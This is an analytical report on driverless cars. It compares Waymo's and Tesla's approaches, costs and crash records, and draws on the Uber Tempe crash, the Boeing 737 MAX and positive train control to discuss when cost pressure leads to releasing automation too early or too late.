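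Meanwhile, Level 2 is a strong competitor to Level 3. BMW's newest Level 2 system costs €1,450 on the iX3, a smaller electric model. It steers at up to 130 kilometres an hour with the driver's hands off the wheel, and it can stop at red lights. It does more of the driving than the Level 3 system did, at about a quarter of the price, because the driver is there to catch its mistakes.

Mercedes-Benz's next system should show whether technical limits or weak demand came first. If it works at 130 kilometres an hour in ordinary weather and sells well at about €6,000, the old system failed because it could do too little. If it works that well but few people buy it, most drivers probably don't value being able to look away from the road enough to cover the cost.

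## Why did Waymo start with costly sensors and Tesla with cheap ones?

Waymo and Tesla kept working on self-driving cars while other carmakers were giving up. Waymo first built a car that could drive without a human, whatever the hardware cost, and is now making it cheaper. Tesla started with a car that ordinary buyers could afford and is trying to make its software good enough to drive alone. Karpathy, who had by then left Tesla, said in a 2024 interview that Waymo had a hardware problem and Tesla a software problem, and that software problems were easier to solve. If the main obstacle is technical, he was probably wrong that the software problem is the easier one.

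### What each sensor measures

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a lidar pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has covered 120 metres, and the object that reflected it is 60 metres away. Many pulses sent in different directions produce a three-dimensional picture of the scene, even in the dark, but thick fog scatters the pulses.

Radar measures speed as well as distance, because radio waves come back from an approaching object at a slightly higher frequency. Radar images are coarse, so software may not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a metal sign above the road.

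Cameras capture colour and fine detail, but a single image contains no distances. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. The software has to use the surroundings, movement between frames and the overlapping views of several cameras to estimate distance.

Tesla's robotaxis have eight cameras and no lidar. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI software, told investors in July 2026 that its cars proved "you can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026). People drive mainly by sight, so cameras must capture most of the information needed to drive. It is less clear whether a computer in a car can interpret that information as well as a brain does.

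### What a second kind of sensor adds

Suppose a car's cameras miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and its lidar misses one equally often. If the two fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. But heavy rain can affect both at once. If the lidar also fails in one of every 100 cases in which the cameras do, the car will miss a pedestrian once in a million encounters. That is one-hundredth as often as with cameras alone, an improvement of two of Karpathy's "nines". At the pace he guessed for Tesla's team, gaining two nines through better software would take three to five years.

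Tesla started removing radar from its cars in 2021. Musk argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between sensors when their readings conflict. A car that brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle will indeed brake for every sensor's false alarms, but engineers can train software on all the sensors together, so that it learns when each is reliable. Waymo's cars use cameras, lidar and radar and have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so any conflict between the sensors can't be very dangerous.

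Extra sensors help only with detection, which was not what went wrong when Waymo's cars passed school buses.

### How Waymo cut the cost

Lidar was once too expensive for Waymo's approach to work in ordinary cars. A single long-range unit cost about $75,000 in the project's early years. Waymo later built its own for about a tenth of that.

| Sensors on each car | Fifth generation (Jaguar) | Sixth generation (Ojai) |
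|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidar units | 5 | 4 |
| Radar units | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Sixteen of the 17 sensors that Waymo removed were cameras, so it kept three independent ways of detecting a pedestrian and saved mostly on duplicate cameras. Outside estimates put the Ojai at about $125,000, compared with $200,000 for the Jaguar. When Waymo designed the Ojai, it could use years of recordings from driverless cars to work out which sensors it didn't need. A company that starts with few sensors can't easily learn from its own fleet what an extra one would have detected.

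### Customers who supervise the software

Tesla is developing self-driving through the driver assistance it sells to car owners, and it can use recordings from their cars to train its software. By the third quarter of 2026, the supervised version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) had 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). These customers buy the cars, pay for the electricity and supervise the software without wages, while Waymo has to pay for all of that itself. Tesla also made an operating profit of $718 million that quarter, which it can use to fund its robotaxis.

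Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo calls the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", meaning that a company that gets most of the way by this route may have to start over with a different approach. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, but Google did try driver assistance. In about 2013, it let employees use a motorway system and found that some of them stopped watching the road and one fell asleep. It then decided to build only cars that needed no human driver.

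In mid-2025 the software was still far from ready to drive alone. Fortune (2025) described a tracker on which volunteers recorded about one critical disengagement every 340 miles, meaning the driver had to take over for safety. If even one in ten of those would have ended in a crash, an unsupervised car would have crashed about every 3,400 miles. Volunteers are not a random sample of drivers, but no plausible correction for that would make the software safe enough to drive alone.

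Tesla's own safety figures for supervised FSD look much better. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Tesla claimed about 5 million miles per major collision in North America. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives 2.9 million miles, probably for roads other than highways, against 505,000 for the average driver. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. Tesla counts a collision if FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if it had switched off by the time of the crash.

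These figures measure a person and the software working together. If a driver switches FSD off before a difficult junction, the hardest miles also count as manual driving. Tesla admits that federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way its own data do, so it estimates the national split from crashes in manually driven Teslas. The figures may show that FSD helps an attentive driver, but we can learn little from them about how well it would drive without one.

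### Taking out the safety monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Moving that person out of the driver's seat put the service in a higher category of automation, so Tesla had to report its crashes under federal rules for automated driving, as ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains.

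The first cars without monitors followed in January 2026. Tesla started driverless service in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* that by August the entire Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still has a safety driver, because Tesla doesn't have the state permits that Waymo holds.

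Removing the monitor lowers the cost of a ride far more than removing the lidar does. A monitor paid $30 an hour for a 15-hour day costs $450. If the car drives 90 passenger miles that day, as Waymo's do in California, the monitor adds $5 per passenger mile. Tesla's low vehicle price was therefore of little commercial use until its software could drive without a monitor.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Tesla’s Robotaxi Numbers Are Heading the Wrong Way* that Tesla's paid robotaxi miles fell by 36 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, even as the service reached new cities. Tesla gave no reason. It may have been replacing a larger monitored fleet with a few driverless cars, or riders may have been losing interest.

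### How far have Tesla's cars driven alone?

| Date in 2026 | Total miles | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | 380,000 | Unsupervised |
| September 3 | Over 1 million | Unsupervised |
| September 30 | About 2 million | Unsupervised |
| October 21 | 3.3 million | Unsupervised |
| December 2 | Over 10 million | "Autonomous", not defined |

The December total may not be comparable with the others. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the total included miles with monitors or tests before paid rides began. Tesla could have reached 10 million unsupervised miles by December if its weekly mileage had grown by about 18 per cent every week from mid-October. That is possible, since it had been reporting double-digit weekly growth for months, but the total would be much less impressive if it included miles driven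 with safety drivers in the Bay Area.

In its best week up to mid-October, Tesla drove 558,000 unsupervised miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week between April and June. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo drove more in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did everywhere. Musk declared victory because Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin that week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. But Waymo's figure was its weekly average for the spring, because the company publishes its mileage about three months late. Tesla may well have been ahead in Austin by October, but that comparison can't establish it.

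### Tesla's crash record

With monitors aboard, Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about eight times the human rate, which it took to be one crash per 500,000 miles. The human figure includes only crashes known to the police, whereas Tesla has to report minor contacts too. TechSpot uses one crash per 200,000 miles to allow for unreported human crashes, which cuts the ratio to about 3.5. Neither ratio accounts for fault, and the monitors presumably prevented some crashes.

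In February 2026, outsiders could not judge fault in Tesla's crashes. Tesla was then the only operator that completely blacked out its crash descriptions, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). It had also amended a report on a July 2025 crash five months after the event, as EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) notes.

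The best count of crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars comes from a critic of the company. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found 24 crashes in federal reports up to September, over nearly 2 million miles. That is about 12 crashes per million miles, or twice the rate in Waymo's California filings for the summer, but the two sets of reports follow different rules and cover different cities.

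Tesla had roughly one driverless crash per 45,000 miles up to July (nine crashes) and roughly one per 100,000 miles in August and September (15 crashes). Motorhead argues that Tesla's safety is getting worse, because driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew faster than crashes. With so few crashes, the improvement in the rate could be partly luck, and late reports may raise the September count.

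A remote operator was driving the car in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, with and without monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such crash among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Tesla's remote staff sometimes steer the car, while Waymo's advise it. This suggests Tesla still relies on people for some driving its software can't do.

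Tesla's record on injuries looks more favourable. In July Elluswamy told investors that the cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". This proved very little, because average human drivers in Austin would have had only about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and none about 29 per cent of the time. By October 18 the evidence was better. In its first robotaxi safety report, Tesla claimed no injuries and no inflated airbags in 3.1 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had nine injury crashes, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026).

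Motorhead counts one driverless crash by September that put somebody in hospital, which conflicts with Tesla's report. If Tesla had one injury crash, its true average over that distance could plausibly be as high as about five, still well below nine. At Waymo's rate in Austin, there would have been about 1.6. Tesla's driverless cars therefore seem to injure people less often than human drivers do, and they may be as safe as Waymo's on the roads they use. But Tesla has driven only about a hundredth of Waymo's distance, and this conclusion depends on Tesla's reports being complete.

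### The Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Two seats are enough for most trips, since Waymo trips carry about 1.4 passengers on average. In November, Tesla put the car on sale to the public for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving software (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). The first month is included, so a buyer will pay about $47,600 for the car and five years of software.

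Tesla has not published what a Cybercab costs to make. If the sale price is a fair guide, a car that lasts five years costs about $16 a day. With the other costs assumed earlier for Waymo, the cost per passenger mile is:

0.75 + (16 + 100) ÷ 90 = $2.04

That is 58 cents less than the $2.62 estimated for Waymo's Ojai. The saving is about $52 per car per day, enough to pay a remote helper for an hour and 45 minutes. Waymo has one helper for every 43 cars. If Tesla needed one for every ten cars, its cost advantage would almost disappear.

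The advantage also depends on keeping the cars busy. On October 21 Tesla had 811 cars authorised for driverless service in Texas. Even if those cars had driven all 558,000 miles of Tesla's best week, they would have averaged only 98 miles a day each, compared with 172 for Waymo's cars in California. Many of the Teslas were new and may not have entered service. But if a Cybercab drove only 45 passenger miles a day, each of those miles would cost about $3.33, more than a passenger mile in an Ojai that drove 90 a day.

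The cars may earn less partly because they avoid highways. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rider's trip in September that took 70 minutes instead of the usual ten. Riders believe that Tesla's cars also avoid level railway crossings, which would explain why this one followed the tracks south until it reached a bridge. The fare was $20, and an ordinary taxi could have driven several ten-minute trips in that time.

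The Cybercab's legal position is also unsettled. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, many of which were written for cars with a human driver. NHTSA began checking Tesla's certification on the day the service opened and sent the company 21 requests for information, with answers due by October 30. If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab doesn't comply, Tesla might have to recall the car, which has no manual controls to fall back on. NHTSA is separately investigating whether Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits near schools.

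The first Cybercabs have had eight crashes in two months, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened in driverless service, at 8 kilometres an hour or less. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard.

### Which order worked better?

If the main obstacle is technical, Waymo's approach should succeed first. Its expensive sensors would make up for weaknesses in the software, and their price would fall while the cars were in service. Tesla would have plenty of affordable cars that still needed supervision. If the main obstacle is economic, Waymo should have become stuck with a reliable car that was too expensive to build in large numbers, while Tesla's cheaper cars spread quickly.

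Until 2026, events closely matched the technical prediction. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla removed its first safety monitors. In 2019, Musk forecast a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. Tesla sold millions of cars throughout that period, and they were cheap enough, but they lacked software that could drive them unsupervised.

Tesla has done better in the past six months. It now runs driverless cars in eight metropolitan areas, so lidar is evidently not essential on city streets in warm places. Its fleet is small but growing much faster than Waymo's did at the same stage. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads, most of them with a person at the wheel. Tesla had the advantage of starting later, when AI was far better and Waymo had already shown that driverless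 taxis could work.

Tesla's low costs have not yet produced the rapid spread that the economic prediction implies. Its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, so at full capacity it would need about two months to build 20,000, the number of cars Waymo wants by the end of 2027. Yet Kothari puts Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet at a little over 1,300 cars. Production has only recently begun, and depots and local staff take time to arrange. But the price of the car clearly doesn't keep Tesla off highways or make its remote operators take over the driving.

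Each company has also had to adopt part of the other's approach. Waymo has removed almost half of its sensors. Tesla, which hoped its software would work anywhere, has launched city by city, with monitors at first and remote drivers in reserve. Elluswamy expects the time it takes to enter a new city to fall towards zero, after which Tesla would open whole states at once. If that happens within the next year or two, starting with a cheap car will look like the better choice for reaching most of the country, even though that approach took longer to produce a driverless car.

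A more demanding test will come from cars that Tesla has already sold. The company has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Owners have already paid for the cameras and computers, so switching the feature on would cost Tesla little beyond the liability. If it stays off in states that allow it, high vehicle costs can't be the reason. Tesla passed over a shareholder's question about upgrading cars with an older computer. If those cars need new hardware to drive themselves, starting cheaply will have postponed some of Tesla's costs rather than avoided them.

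The Cybercab will face the same test sooner. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reported in October that private buyers would not be able to use the Cybercab at first. An owner of an ordinary Tesla can take over when the software reaches its limits, but a Cybercab can go only where Tesla trusts it to drive alone.

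## Has cost pressure released automation too early, or kept it out too long?

When Tesla removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis, it saved their wages and took on more of the risk of a crash. Any company that automates a dangerous task has to decide when the system is safe enough to run. Cost can lead it to release a system too soon, or to leave out one that would save lives.

### When does it pay to release?

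Suppose a company has a driverless car that works but still crashes too often. Each extra month of testing costs the company a month's revenue but prevents some crashes after release. The company gains from more testing as long as those crashes would have cost it more than the lost revenue, and it releases the car when the two amounts are equal.

Say the service would earn $3 million a month after running costs. Each month of testing prevents less harm than the one before, because engineers find the commonest faults first:

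| Extra month of testing | Crash harm it prevents |
|---|---|
| First | $16 million |
| Second | $8 million |
| Third | $4 million |
| Fourth | $2 million |

Suppose a third month of testing would prevent $4 million of harm and lose a company $3 million in revenue, while a fourth would cost more than it saved. If the company pays for all the harm its cars do, it will test for three months. If it pays for only half, because some victims never claim and others recover only part of their losses, the third month would save it just $2 million, so it will release the cars after two. Skipping the third month leaves the company $1 million better off and everyone else $2 million worse off.

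Benefits that the company cannot charge for cause the opposite error, releasing too late. Suppose the cars replace more dangerous human drivers and so spare pedestrians and other motorists $3 million of harm a month, but those people pay the company nothing. With this benefit included, each month of delay costs society $6 million, so the best time to release is after two months. A company that pays for all its own harm will still wait three months, because the only loss it counts from delay is its own revenue.

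The two errors can cancel out. With those outside benefits, a company that paid for only half its harm would release its service at the right time, after two months. Making companies liable for more of the harm they do could therefore delay a useful service too long, unless somebody also rewards them for the crashes they prevent.

The example assumes the company knows how much harm another month of testing would prevent. Real companies have to guess, and managers in a hurry have a reason to guess low.

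### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software, had an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

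| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
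| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests.

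The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, but it did not brake for the next full second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The software was supposed to use that second to check the hazard while the operator took over, but no alarm alerted the operator. By then, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown.

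After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake more abruptly. By a rough calculation, braking under the new limits, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed to about 23 miles an hour.

The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo both gave technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a good result, but when a British research centre tested the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

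By December 2018 Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. It had also changed its software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before impact. None of these repairs required new technology, so Uber could probably have made them before the crash. The repairs don't show that the car was ready for general use, since Uber had months to study this one crash. When it resumed testing, it did so only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour.

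### One operator instead of two

Uber's staffing is the clearest sign of cost pressure at the company. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Cruise was still using two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

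Keeping the second operator in each of Uber's 40 Tempe cars would have been fairly cheap. At an assumed $30 an hour for 16 hours a day, it would have cost about $7 million a year. Uber spent $457 million on self-driving cars and related research in 2018.

The operator in the crash was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to prevent the crash. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. A colleague in the next seat might have noticed the phone or seen Herzberg. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

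The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross, which drugs may have affected. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan.

Uber's incentive to test faster was to have a product sooner, not to collect fares, since it had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars by the time of the crash. Strangers such as Herzberg bore much of the risk. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

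### Do investors pay for safety?

A company that depends on investors' money has to convince them as well as its customers. Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, built trucks that drove themselves on highways while a person watched remotely and took over for the last few miles. In 2019 it ran one for about nine miles on a Florida highway with nobody aboard. It closed in March 2020 after failing to raise more money.

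Starsky co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher told Automotive News that the company's emphasis on safety was unpopular with investors, as Gizmodo Australia reported. In FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure*, he explains that the safety work was "invisible" to them. They could see that the truck had driven without a person, but they couldn't check his claim that the chance of a fatal accident was one in a million. They were impressed by competitors' trucks that could sometimes change lanes by themselves, even though making such a feature reliable could take 10 to 1,000 times as much work as making it function sometimes.

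If investors can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, they have no reason to pay more for the safe one. A start-up that spends its money on testing will then have less to show at its next funding round than one that spends it on new features.

Founders of failed companies have reasons to blame their investors, and Seltz-Axmacher's own account includes other explanations. Investors disliked Starsky's plan to operate the trucks itself because they preferred businesses with higher profit margins. They had also lost enthusiasm for technology companies after disappointing share offerings by Uber and Lyft. Starsky raised $20.3 million in all, while its rival TuSimple raised about $298 million, a gap probably too large for safety work alone to explain. TuSimple's investors had paid for more than a good demonstration, since the company ran a truck with nobody aboard in December 2021.

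### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had far more money than Starsky, and a regulator had to approve its work, but the company still released flight-control software that contributed to two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The 737 MAX was an update of a much older aircraft, with larger engines in a different position. The new engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose rose too steeply, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down.

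A vane on the outside of the aircraft measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. If the software had compared both sensors, it could have detected the disagreement and stayed off, as Boeing later redesigned it to do.

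The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how this happened. Boeing was relying on the pilots as a backup. Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing reported this result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines or their pilots. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had asked the FAA to let it omit the system from the flight manual.

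Boeing stood to save a lot of money if pilots could switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training. Airlines that already flew the previous 737 did not want to take pilots off duty for simulator sessions, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required them. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $391 million with that one customer.

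Internal records link this goal to specific decisions. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Managers also rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might lead to simulator training.

The evidence that money explains the single sensor is weaker. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, he didn't know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had struggled. His testimony suggests ignorance more than a deliberate decision to save money, although a company under less time pressure might have made sure he knew.

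The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and severely criticized both Boeing and the FAA. Both had suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules. The committee partly accepted this, but took it as proof that the rules were inadequate. The FAA had let Boeing employees check much of the work on its behalf, and at least four of them knew about the ten-second test and did not report it.

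Harm that Boeing didn't have to pay for can't fully explain its mistake, because the company ended up paying heavily. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, and by January 2020 the company itself estimated them at over $18 billion. Risking an $18 billion loss to avoid a $391 million penalty makes financial sense only if the chance of disaster is below about 2 per cent. Other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training, so the true break-even chance was higher. Still, Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, and it probably went ahead because its managers thought them extremely unlikely.

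### Positive train control

American railways, by contrast, took decades to adopt positive train control, which could have prevented many collisions. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives speed limits and signals by radio, and calculates the distance the train needs to stop. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time.

The system also has to keep trains out of sections of track where people are working. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stay out of work zones on freeways. The task is easier on a railway because trains can't steer around a barrier and dispatchers control who may use each section of track.

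In August 1969 two commuter trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the safety board recommended that the government study automatic train control. It repeated the advice after later accidents and put the technology on its list of most wanted improvements in 1990. By 2020 the board had investigated more than 150 accidents since Darien that such a system could have prevented. Those accidents killed more than 300 people.

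The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, long held that the safety benefits of positive train control didn't justify its cost. In 2010 it estimated that 20 years of the system would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion, about 20 times the safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Three hundred deaths in 50 years is six a year, or 120 over 20 years. The Department of Transportation then valued a life at about $6 million, so preventing all 120 deaths would be worth about $720 million. At the lower cost estimate, the railways would be spending about $80 million for each death avoided. Between 200 and 300 people were dying at American level crossings every year, and the same money might have saved many more lives there.

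On September 12, 2008, a commuter train driver who had been texting went through a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died. Within five weeks, Congress passed and the president signed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. The costs and the technology were much the same as before the crash, but Congress was now willing to make the railways pay.

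Most railways missed the deadline. They had to equip thousands of locomotives, find radio frequencies, and make their systems work on each other's track. Congress extended the deadline to 2018 and allowed further extensions to 2020. In May 2015 a passenger train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people, and in December 2017 a similar derailment in Washington State killed three. Positive train control would have prevented both. It was working on all 57,536 miles of required route by December 2020.

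Positive train control was an unusually clear case of an economic obstacle. Railways had used simpler automatic braking on some lines since the 1920s, so they knew that a machine could stop a train. But the missed deadlines show that deploying a known technology can take years of engineering after someone agrees to pay for it.

Whether better train control came too late depends on what benefits the regulator's estimate left out. A 2004 study for the regulator suggested that it might also help railways use their track more efficiently, which could have made it worth the cost, but the railways disputed this. Without such benefits, the delay was defensible, even though people died because of it.

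### Who paid, and who was at risk?

| Case | Who saved money at first | Who bore the risk | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Uber | Pedestrians and other road users | A death, after which Uber stopped testing and Arizona suspended it |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing and its customers | Passengers and crew | A second crash, then grounding |
| Positive train control | Railways | Passengers and crew | The Chatsworth crash, then a law |

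The people at risk had little say in any of these decisions. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and airline passengers could hardly have asked how many sensors the software used. In all three cases, companies changed what they did only after people died, and they did not bear the full cost of those deaths. The law capped passengers' total claims from a single rail accident at $200 million, and the judge who divided that sum among the Chatsworth victims said it was not enough.

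But the remedies differ. The railways understood their own costs well enough, so only a law or a subsidy was likely to change their minds. Boeing and Uber misjudged how dangerous their systems were, and having to pay more after a crash does little to correct a mistake that managers don't know they are making. An outside engineer with access to Boeing's test results might have done more to correct Boeing's mistake.

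These cases are also a biased sample, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a release that kills people, but nobody investigates a hurried release that goes well. The people who died because a company waited too long are even harder to identify.

### Can fear for reputation make companies too cautious?

A company that releases a dangerous car can lose far more than the cost of the harm the car causes. Cruise lost its driverless permits after a crash that a human driver had started, and its parent company later closed its robotaxi business. If lost customers and permits raise a company's loss to two dollars for every dollar of harm, the company in the earlier example would test for four months, because the fourth month would save it $4 million and cost it $3 million in revenue. That is two months longer than the best testing time when the outside benefits are counted.

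Such caution can also hurt people. Waymo's cars have had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than its baseline for human drivers. In the spring of 2026 they drove roughly 17 million miles a month, so keeping a service of that size off the road would mean about 50 more injury crashes a month. The true number is probably lower, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or ridden with a better driver than average.

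Reputation has the opposite effect when companies share it. Toyota paused its road tests in the United States after Uber's crash in Tempe, although its cars were not involved. Part of the damage from a bad release therefore falls on rivals, which gives each company less reason to wait. A start-up about to run out of money has even less reason, because it may not survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

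Fear for reputation can also lead a company to hide a fault. In August 2017 Boeing learned that a cockpit warning did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. It was meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered it essential to safety. Boeing planned to fix the warning in 2020 and prepared a notice to airlines, but did not send the notice until after the Lion Air crash.

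## How safe should a driverless car be before it is released?

A regulator deciding when to allow a driverless car has to choose how safe it must be, then find out whether it is that safe. Measuring how often it causes deaths takes an enormous amount of driving, because even bad drivers rarely kill anyone.

### How many miles would prove it?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Both worked at RAND, an American research institute. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was 0.0000000109. A car with the same death rate would drive n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse than that, this probability must fall to 5 per cent:

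(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths on average, and the chance of no deaths would be one in 20.

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has collected its evidence mostly by carrying passengers. In spring 2026, its fleet took less than six weeks to drive as far as those 100 cars would in a year.

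By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes that involved its driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding SUV hit vehicles stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, killing one person. The Understanding AI newsletter article *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* says the crash was not Waymo's fault. That September a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a car park and being thrown into the path of another vehicle.

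Human drivers' death rate also includes crashes that were somebody else's fault, so both deaths count. Each one raises the distance needed for the same confidence:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
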